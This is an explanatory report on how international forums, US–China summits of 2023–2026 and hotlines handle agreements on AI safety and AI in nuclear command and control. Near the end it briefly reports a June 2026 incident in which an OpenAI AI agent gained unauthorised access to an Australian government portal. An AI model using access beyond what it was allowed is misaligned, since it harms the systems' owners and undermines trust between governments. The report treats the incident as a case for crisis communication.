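# International forums as venues for AI safety and nuclear risk agreements

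## Forums, forms of agreement and decision rules

International forums are settings in which governments regularly meet or communicate and can reach agreements. They range from a channel between two capitals to the UN General Assembly, where 193 states have one vote each, and include treaty conferences, leaders' summits, expert groups in Geneva and a growing number of meetings on artificial intelligence (AI). Among other subjects, governments use them to discuss the dangers of advanced AI, of nuclear war and, more recently, of the two combined. No treaty yet deals with AI in nuclear weapon systems. Governments have issued only a handful of short political statements on it, partly because of who sits in the forums, what they may discuss and how they decide.

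### Three subjects and where they meet

AI safety agreements aim to keep the most capable AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Governments might, for example, promise to test systems before release or to tell each other about accidents. There is no universally agreed definition of AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Governments also lack a common name for it. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has officially used "superintelligence" (SI), where Chinese texts of the same agreements use "AI".

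Crisis communication is the ability of governments to reach one another quickly when something alarming happens and explain what they are doing. The model is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Nuclear risk is the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon, on purpose or by mistake. It depends on how many weapons there are, who holds them, and how quickly their owners can fire them.

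Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put their combined inventory at 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises only five of the nine as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. These five also hold the permanent seats on the UN Security Council, which carry veto power. Of the other four, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

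The three subjects meet in nuclear command and control (NC3). NC3 consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communication links through which a state detects attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), written by a retired US general, describes the American system. Staff keep the forces trained and supplied, draw up plans, watch for threats, help the president decide and then carry out the decision. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for this work. If an AI system within NC3 raised a false alarm of a missile attack, it would be both an AI accident and a nuclear danger, and a phone call to the other capital might be the only quick way to check.

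In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such a false positive from a false negative, in which the system misses a real attack. Tuning a detector to miss fewer attacks is likely to cause more false alarms. Machine learning adds other problems, because there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from, an enemy can tamper with the training data, and the people who read the output often cannot tell how the system arrived at it.

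AI could lengthen or shorten the time leaders have to make decisions. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) weighs the danger of false alarms against the possibility that AI models, which can recognise patterns faster than human analysts, might give leaders more time to think and de-escalate. But Shanahan worries about AI that can reliably find an adversary's mobile missile launchers and submerged submarines, which states count on to survive a first strike. A government that no longer trusts these weapons to survive has a reason to launch on warning, firing before the incoming warheads land, and may then have only minutes to decide. Neighbouring states have even less time. Su and colleagues report that, after the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an Indian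 cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

Another risk is over-reliance on machine advice, which researchers call automation bias. People who are short of time and under stress tend to trust the machine, and according to Su and colleagues, operators may in time mistake its suggestions for their own judgement. This matters even if the AI is used outside nuclear command. It may sort satellite images or summarise intelligence several steps earlier, and Shanahan points out that the leader who makes the final decision may not know it was used.

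Sources disagree about how close any of this is. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is sceptical, arguing that militaries buy AI to save money, time and staff, and do not feel those pressures in nuclear warfighting. Shanahan, writing in September 2025, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal nuclear decision-making, but thought its spread through neighbouring systems "all but certain". The Federation of American Scientists (2025) found growing interest in AI for American nuclear command and no government guidance to limit it. These views are more compatible than they sound, because in all of them people still give the launch order. The open question is how much of the information behind that order will come from machines.

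A human control commitment is a pledge that people, not AI systems, will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. It is governments' main answer so far, and its exact wording matters. In 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Read strictly, this covers only the final decision. In a 2022 working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which also covers the warnings and advice that inform them. Shanahan notes that the paper does not mention AI.

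### What an agreement binds a state to

The title of an international text does little to determine whether it is a treaty. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a text is a treaty if states conclude it in writing, under international law, and intend it to create legal rights and duties. The 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, for example, while the 1992 Rio Declaration only states aspirations.

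| Form | What it binds a state to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Legal duties, once the state has ratified or joined; states that stay out owe nothing under it | The NPT |
| UN General Assembly resolution | As a rule nothing in law; it is a recommendation | Resolution 79/239 on military AI (2024) |
| UN Security Council decision | Legal duties for all UN members, provided no permanent member vetoes it | Resolution 1540 on keeping weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups (2004) |
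| Political declaration | A public promise without legal force | The US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI (2023) |
| Memorandum of understanding | Whatever the signatories intended, legal or political | The US–Soviet hotline memorandum (1963) |
| Technical arrangement | Working procedures between agencies, often under a broader agreement | The lines, offices and message formats of a hotline |

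A treaty becomes binding in stages. Negotiators adopt a text, governments sign it, and most major treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them. Years can pass between these stages, and the last may never happen. The General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the treaty has still not entered into force because several states whose ratification is required have not ratified it.

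Lawyers signal that a text is non-binding through its vocabulary. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake", to prefer "should" or "intend to", and to write "Participants" instead of the "Parties" used in treaties. Memoranda cause the most confusion. The United States has signed some that it considers legally binding, whereas in British usage, according to the Inner Temple Library, a memorandum records an arrangement without legal force. Two governments could therefore sign the same memorandum but disagree about whether it is binding, and the American guidance recommends that both sides confirm this beforehand. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is still working on the distinction. Its Drafting Committee had provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements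 by June 2026, when Fife (2026) presented them.

Governments have good reasons to choose the weaker forms. A political declaration needs no ratification, so it can take effect the day leaders announce it, and they can revise it as the technology changes. It may carry moral and political weight, but a later government can drop it without breaking the law. The September 2026 agreement between the United States and China is of this kind. It provides for a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make a rival's behaviour easier to read and so lower the risk of war by mistake. They have no verification or enforcement and don't limit what either country may build, so Lonergan declines to call them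 arms control. That seems right, and the lack of verification also helps explain why the two governments could agree on them, since checking a rival's AI is far harder than responding to its warnings.

### What a forum can produce

A forum's membership, mandate, decision rule, form of outcomes and follow-up largely determine what it can produce.

A forum's membership determines which governments can consent to an agreement made there. Talks among the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT leave out the four other nuclear-armed states, as do NPT conferences. Talks between the United States and China leave out Russia, which together with the United States owns most of the world's nuclear warheads.

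A forum's mandate sets what its members may discuss, and often for how long. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have an expert group in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The convention covers conventional arms, so it is poorly suited to discussions of nuclear command. The parties also decide at their annual meeting whether and how the group's work continues, as the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) records for 2023. A state that dislikes where a discussion is heading can fight over the mandate before anyone has drafted a rule.

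The Conference on Disarmament, also in Geneva, is an extreme case of this. Its members must agree on a mandate before they negotiate anything. Some want a treaty to end production of material for nuclear bombs. Others put first a convention against nuclear weapons as such, or legal assurances that nuclear powers will not attack states without nuclear weapons. Each camp can block the others' priority. As a result, according to *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, a paper by two UN disarmament officials (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), the Conference has gone more than 25 years without substantive negotiations.

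Forums also differ in what they can produce. UN groups of governmental experts write reports with recommendations, summits issue declarations, and a conference with a negotiating mandate can adopt a treaty. Whether anyone returns to the text afterward depends on the arrangements for follow-up. NPT parties review their treaty at a conference about every five years, and a hotline needs staff at both ends every day. A summit series with no permanent secretariat depends on a government offering to host the next summit.

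### The consensus rule

Most disarmament forums adopt a text only if no participating state objects. According to the glossary of InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental treaties, the chair asks whether there is consensus and, if nobody formally objects, announces "It is so decided". Consensus is weaker than unanimity, because a delegation may dislike much of the text, put its reservations on record and still let it pass. In a paper for the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2007), the secretariat collected the opinions of UN lawyers on consensus. They held that, where the rules also permit voting, any member may insist on a vote, and a decision adopted by consensus is no more binding than one adopted by vote.

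Governments have stretched the rule further by "dissociating" themselves from passages they reject. In July 2025 the United States let a UN report on cyber security pass but dissociated itself from several paragraphs, including ones that mentioned gender and the Sustainable Development Goals. This practice lets states adopt a text despite objections to parts of it, but Ebo and Prizeman warn that it also encourages them to pick the parts they like, "à la carte".

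The case for consensus is strongest for weapons agreements, because states treat security as the core of their sovereignty and a nuclear power will not carry out a disarmament text it has rejected. But Mexico and others argue that the rule has become a veto for a few. States can hold to consensus even when the rules allow a vote. NPT conferences may adopt a decision by a two-thirds majority once efforts at consensus have failed and 48 hours have passed, but the parties have never used that power, since most of them think a divided outcome would be politically weak. The 2015 conference broke down over a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons and the 2022 conference over Ukraine, and the parties again failed to reach consensus in 2026.

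Consensus is harder to reach when more states must agree. Suppose each state independently accepts a text with a hypothetical probability of 0.99. The probability that all *n* states accept is then 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 0.98 for two states, 0.28 for the CCW's 128 parties and 0.15 for the NPT's 191. Under a two-thirds rule, the same 191 states would almost always pass the text.

These figures are not forecasts. The assumption of independence is wrong, because refusals are not spread randomly across the membership. Russia broke consensus on the NPT text in 2022, and Iran, North Korea and Syria formally objected when negotiators tried to conclude the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. If 126 of the CCW's parties would accept anything and two rival powers would each independently accept with probability 0.5, the chance of consensus is 0.25, whether the full conference meets or only the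 two rivals do. Without the rivals, agreement is certain, but it is useless if its purpose was to restrain them.

Rivals' answers also depend on each other. A text may displease one rival because it pleases the other, which pushes the chance that both accept below 0.25. If the two settle the matter privately first, so that they accept or refuse together, the chance rises to 0.5. Which states take part therefore matters more than how many do, and the outcome of a large conference may depend on a conversation held elsewhere. However, Ebo and Prizeman observe that states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects, so a lone refusal in the record may conceal several.

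### Votes without the states concerned

Deciding by vote removes the veto that consensus gives each state. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, regularly votes. At its eightieth session, in 2025, it voted on 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted. Supporters of a treaty blocked in a consensus forum can also take the text to the Assembly. Australia did so with the test ban in 1996, after India blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament. Russia accepted the move but insisted that it set no precedent, arguing that treaties made in the Conference should follow that body's own practice. The backers of the Arms Trade Treaty also went to the Assembly in 2013 and won by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

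A majority can adopt a treaty that the states concerned then ignore. In 2017, states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, but none of the five nuclear-weapon states took part in the negotiations. The treaty's supporters were tired of waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm, since the NPT obliges those powers to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against the treaty because it found the text incompatible with its duties to the alliance, too weak on verification and a danger to the NPT. France objected that a treaty written without regard to the security context and the role of deterrence would not lead to the dismantling of any weapon. The treaty has some value because its supporters have bound themselves and put their view on record, but it creates no duty for any nuclear-armed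 state.

Ebo and Prizeman suggest that flexible voting rules could work for norms about humane conduct in war, because many states can apply such norms at once, but that measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that own them. By that test, measures on AI in nuclear command also need the owners' consent, since only the nine nuclear-armed governments can change how their own systems work. The General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject by vote in 2025, but it can only put pressure on those governments to act.

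### Forum shopping

States take proposals to the forum whose members, rules and form of outcome suit their aims, a practice political scientists call forum shopping. If no forum is suitable, they may create one. The standard example is the ban on landmines. When the CCW's parties could not agree on comprehensive measures, Canada invited willing governments to Ottawa in 1996. Norway then held a treaty conference in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. A ban on cluster munitions later took a similar route. Both campaigns quickly produced strong treaties, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

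States that fear losing a vote also choose forums to their advantage. They tend to favour consensus bodies or small groups where nobody can outvote them, and they can argue with some justice that the states with the weapons talk there.

Several groups of states discussed military AI outside the UN before the General Assembly first took up the subject in 2024, according to UNODA. In *The European Union's missing voice*, Javadi, Onderco and Vanhoonacker (2025) studied how Austria, France, Germany and the Netherlands chose among four venues between 2019 and 2024: the EU, the UN, the US-led declaration of 2023 and the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. The researchers compared the venues by how binding their outcomes were and how far they included companies and civil society. The four governments wanted different policies, yet all leaned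 towards flexible groups of willing states and passed over the EU, although all four are members. In the researchers' view, the EU's limited powers over defence do not fully explain this, given how much it has done to arm and fund Ukraine.

It is unclear whether forum shopping is harmful on balance. It lets governments play one body off against another, and it can leave several overlapping texts with no agreement on which takes precedence. It also lets governments take a proposal blocked in one forum to another. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, saw merit in a well-designed central body for AI but thought that locking in a bad one could be worse than having many bodies.

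Su and colleagues think a new forum on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic for now, because the nuclear-armed states distrust one another and differ widely in how far they have brought AI into their forces. They would start with risk reduction in existing settings. Less formal ones such as REAIM could try out ideas among states with and without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear-weapon states or a UN body might take them up later.

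## United States–China leaders' meetings and the dialogue on AI

Meetings between the presidents of the United States and China are the smallest forum in which an agreement on advanced AI could matter a great deal, because the two countries lead in the technology and both have nuclear weapons. The forum has no secretariat or voting rule, and either president can block a proposal by declining to announce it. Five meetings since November 2023 have touched on AI. They led to one round of official talks and a sentence on nuclear weapons under President Joe Biden, and to a new dialogue and a planned channel for AI incidents under President Donald Trump. After the latest meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, a member of Trump's cabinet said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but China's published account does not mention this.

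### How a meeting becomes an agreement

Officials do most of the work before the leaders meet, as they did for the Washington summit of September 2026. Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in May that their governments should talk about AI, but officials still had to set a date and decide what to propose. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that by 21 July they were planning talks for the weeks before Xi's visit. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met China's Vice-Premier, He Lifeng, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the meeting as consultations on trade and economics, and added in a single closing line that the teams had also discussed AI. Lonergan writes that American officials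 used the meeting to propose a dialogue through which the two governments would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. The White House published a list of outcomes late on Friday 25 September, and China published its own the next day. Both lists included the dialogue and the channel and set the next exchange for November, so the work went back to officials.

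The two governments announced these outcomes in separate readouts, each government's own summary of what the leaders discussed and agreed. Writing separately saves officials from having to negotiate common wording and lets each side choose terms it can defend at home, but outsiders then have to compare the versions. The two governments have almost certainly agreed on a commitment if it appears in both readouts. If only one mentions it, the commitment may be real, or it may be one side's interpretation of a vaguer conversation. A minister's recollection on television is even weaker evidence, because the other side has not had to accept the wording.

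### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi discussed AI at their meeting in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to the White House readout, the two presidents saw a need for official talks to "address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety". The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found the Chinese readout vaguer and called the result modest because neither government had explained what form the talks would take. But both governments had committed to holding talks, and China's state news agency led with that commitment in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (Xinhua, 2023).

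The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after the leaders asked for them. According to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation and brought officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. China put its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania in charge, with the technical ministries in support. These choices suggest, according to the article, that Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while Beijing saw the talks as another way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used talks on climate.

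The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry, above all the export controls on chips. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role in writing global rules, which the United States did not endorse. The American readout described the discussion as "candid and constructive", and the Chinese one as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The talks produced no joint statement or common project.

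The two countries held no second round under Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. Trump's return to office in January 2025 accounts for much of the gap. According to Geopolitechs, his government was lukewarm about AI safety talks at first, and the two countries mostly negotiated over chips and computing power.

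The best-known outcome of this forum came at Biden and Xi's last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) reported for Reuters that, according to the White House, the two presidents "affirmed the need" to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to the same account, they also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary included the same point about nuclear weapons. A White House official told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before.

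The sentence is narrow. It leaves out the warnings and advice that feed into the decision, and it does not mention AI, although the White House presented it as a statement about AI. "Affirmed the need" is also weaker than a promise to act. Biden had nine weeks left in office, and the sentence did not call for officials to follow up. It is valuable because the leaders of two rival nuclear powers put the same principle on record, and either country can now hold the other to it.

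The same meeting showed how little this changed the rivalry. In his opening remarks, Xi attacked American export controls, saying "'Small yard, high fences' is not what a major country should pursue" (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2024). The phrase refers to Washington's policy of guarding a few technologies very strictly. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said his team was urging the incoming Trump administration to keep the controls.

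### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of 2026 during Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. A reader with only the American account, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May, would conclude that AI did not come up. The document covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but does not mention AI.

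China disclosed the agreement two days later, and only because a reporter asked. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that the two leaders had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on it.

American officials partly confirmed this in interviews collected by Geopolitechs. Asked about guardrails on Fox News, Trump said that the leaders had discussed them, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing". He then said that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models from groups outside any government's control. He added that the Americans did not want to stifle innovation, and that China was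 willing to talk while it was substantially behind.

The two governments wanted different things from the summit. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the readouts for the Council on Foreign Relations and concluded that Washington was advertising deals while Beijing was advertising a doctrine, "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side would gain by striking first. Here it describes the whole relationship, including trade. The White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", while China's later list of the Washington outcomes uses "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

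Beijing's claim about AI proved correct. The White House confirmed the dialogue in writing in September, so its silence in May had not meant that there was no agreement. This precedent is relevant to Shenzhen, where the two governments' positions are reversed.

### Washington, September 2026

Neither government was enthusiastic about restraint that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other prominent figures in the AI industry were calling for stricter regulation, which Amodei argued would need cooperation with China. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the AI race, while Chinese-backed media described Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States win it. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators were also suspicious of the summit because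 they thought Washington wanted AI talks out of fear of losing its lead, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July.

On the day of the meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. Xi said the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". China's readout repeats the point about human control and adds that the two countries can jointly prevent AI misuse.

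None of that appears in the passages on AI that the two governments published at the end of the visit. The two versions match almost word for word, which suggests that officials agreed on a common text and each side then made small changes. The American version is in the White House's list. The Chinese version is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

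| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
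| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts differ most visibly in the name they use, but this is probably the least important difference. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American text is not limited to machines that outperform people at everything. However, according to Berkowitz's (2026) Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, and the Chinese text does not support this claim.

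The differences in verbs and dates are slightly more substantive. "Established" implies that the dialogue already existed on 25 September, while the Chinese wording describes a decision to create it. Both sides wrote of the "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the talks in New York as the first. Unlike "in November", "by November" allowed a meeting before that month.

The two texts have little in common beyond committing the governments to exchange views once, by the end of November, and to set up a channel. Neither passage specifies which officials are in charge or how often they should meet after that. Neither defines an incident, so it was unclear, as Berkowitz noted, what would be serious enough to report. Outside its eight points, China's list also includes an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

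China's list also omits the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Xi's remarks that week about keeping AI under human control concern AI as a whole and do not mention nuclear weapons. Lonergan sees an echo of Lima in them, and the language is similar, but remarks by Xi alone do not renew a commitment that both leaders made.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out his hopes for the next meeting on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) carried Reuters' report of the remarks. He said the Shenzhen summit would advance the new dialogue, which aimed to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and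 for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". This agenda was much fuller than the one in the September texts.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They discussed nuclear arms in a separate meeting with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that an agreement on military AI was one of the trip's main achievements. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), another Reuters report, published by AsiaOne. He also said they had agreed that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he reworded this as "no major military operation should be launched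 without a human being involved".

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of the same meeting, has only one sentence on AI, attributed to Xi alone. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not quote him on military uses or mention the dialogue or the incident channel. Xinhua reports one agreement by both sides, to draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability, but does not say whether the plan will cover AI.

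The evidence for the existence and wording of a military AI agreement therefore rests on Bessent's account. He was in a position to know, having travelled to China for the summit and led the preparatory talks in September. Xi's public remarks are compatible with Bessent's account, and the Beijing summit showed that one side can stay silent about a real agreement for months. But the leaders may have exchanged general sentiments about human control, which Bessent then described as something more definite on the way home. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, goes further, reporting agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, a phrase absent from the Chinese account.

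If Bessent's description is accurate, the agreement is wider than the one in Lima but looser. The Lima agreement covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent first described the new one as covering "any military decisions", but his next two descriptions covered only "major" actions or operations, and he did not say what counts as major. An order to fire a nuclear weapon clearly would, but a strike by a single drone might well not. The wording on the human role is also weaker. The Lima agreement called for human "control", whereas a human can be "involved" in a decision just by approving, in a few seconds, whatever the machine recommends.

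It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session, and so whether it produced anything. On 10 November Bessent still spoke of its work in the future tense, and nine days later Xi called for more communication on AI without mentioning a session. The September texts were vague enough that either government could count a conversation between the delegations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that a working group on agriculture would soon follow (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

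### Chips, trade and personal ties

On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing chips. Bessent defended the restrictions in the same interview in which he announced the military agreement. He said that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, from the company's second tier, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He saw no contradiction with the military agreement, because he considered keeping a human involved in major military operations to be unrelated to competition.

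The United States defends its chip export controls by arguing that the most advanced chips end up in weapons and surveillance systems, and that a government shouldn't supply a military rival. Beijing sees the same government proposing to cooperate on AI safety while trying to hold back China's AI industry, so any American suggestion that Chinese developers should test more or move more slowly looks like another form of export control. Chinese officials have therefore used the safety talks to complain about chips, as they did in Geneva. That gives Washington grounds to suspect that Beijing values the talks mainly as a way to seek relief from the controls. Both suspicions are reasonable, and a dialogue about AI risk cannot resolve either of them.

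Trade also complicates the AI dialogue. Nothing published shows issue linkage, which would make agreement on AI depend on concessions on trade, but the AI and trade talks share negotiators and a calendar. Security officials and diplomats led the American side of the AI talks in 2024, but in 2026 the Treasury Secretary has led it, opposite the vice-premier who handles trade. This has helped the AI talks in one respect, because the trade talks already had momentum and direct access to both leaders. However, AI now has to compete with trade issues such as soybeans for the negotiators' time.

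Many other issues compete with AI for a place on the two governments' agenda. In Washington the two sides extended their trade truce by only two months, to 10 January 2027, and *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) observes that this pushed tariffs, rare earths and technology restrictions into the next round. American officials were complaining that China's deliveries of rare earths and some of its farm purchases had fallen short. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls, and to get Washington to restrain Taiwan. Taiwan came up again in Shenzhen, where Xi told Trump to "do the right thing". If any of these disputes flares up, the officials responsible for AI would also have to rescue the trade truce.

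George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two governments might prefer to begin with an easier topic, such as farm trade, to build trust. That is a sensible way to bargain, but it would delay talks on AI while the technology advances quickly.

The forum also depends heavily on Xi and Trump personally. Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told him that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Good relations between leaders can resolve issues that officials cannot, and four meetings in one year would provide unusually frequent deadlines. But Trump's remark can also be read as a warning, because the Geneva talks lapsed when one of the two leaders changed, and the agreements of 2026 could lapse in the same way.

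In September, Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested that the two governments were trying to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). For AI, that would take named officials who meet on fixed dates whether or not a summit is coming, but the September passages provide for neither.

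Finally, neither government can check how the other uses AI in military decisions. An outside observer might see that an army had moved, but not whether an officer had considered the order or just passed on a machine's recommendation. This weakness applies to the Lima affirmation and to any agreement on military AI that the leaders reached in Shenzhen.

### Whether such modest steps are worth having

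People who favour the dialogue disagree about what it should aim to do. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes and rejects two ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's development of AI somewhat and American capabilities modestly. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, does not expect arms control but thinks the two governments could define red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. The paper argues that McGuire's approach mistakes the dialogue for an arms control negotiation, and that even Triolo's goes beyond what the next phase can deliver.

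McGuire's position is reasonable if the danger comes from what the most capable systems can do, because a dialogue that leaves both countries free to build those systems does not reduce the danger. The talks might even let both leaders claim to be dealing with the problem. But limits on capability would require each government to trust figures it cannot check, at a time when one of them is tightening chip controls and both describe AI as a race. Insisting on limits first would probably mean no talks, as was the case between May 2024 and autumn 2026.

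The smaller steps require much less trust. As Lonergan points out, they leave the balance between the two countries unchanged, so neither side has to fear being cheated out of its position. The two governments also share some concerns. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and of conflicts escalating. Xiao, at Tsinghua, argues that practical cooperation should proceed alongside competition, without waiting for the distrust to end.

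A recent accident suggests how the dialogue could help. In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack by Washington. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to work out quickly whether the breach was a malfunction or an American operation. If they knew whom to ask and had already heard how the other side tests and supervises its models, an innocent explanation would be easier to offer and somewhat easier to believe, though this would not help if the explanation were a lie.

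By that reasoning, the steps are worthwhile if officials meet, mainly to guard against accidents and misread intentions. The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, less than a month before the trade truce expires.

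## Hotlines, notification agreements and the planned channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The first arrangement of this kind between governments was the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963. Leader hotlines connect heads of government. Military lines connect defence ministers or commanders, who use them mostly to discuss ships, aircraft and troops. Notification centres exchange routine messages, such as advance notice of a missile test, so that nobody mistakes a planned event for an attack. Any of these can carry a message in minutes, but the message does little good unless officials know when to send one and somebody at the other end is willing to respond. Neither government has published rules for when to send a message on the AI channel or for responding to one.

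### How a message gets through

A crisis message begins when someone notices something alarming, such as an unexpected missile track on a radar screen. Their government then decides whether to tell the other side. A few agreements require notification for listed events, but most leave the decision to officials.

The approval needed to send a message depends on the channel. On a leader hotline, the president or prime minister approves the text, and on a military line, a minister or senior commander does. A duty officer at a notification centre usually needs no such approval, because the two governments have already agreed on the format and the officer only fills in details such as the date and place.

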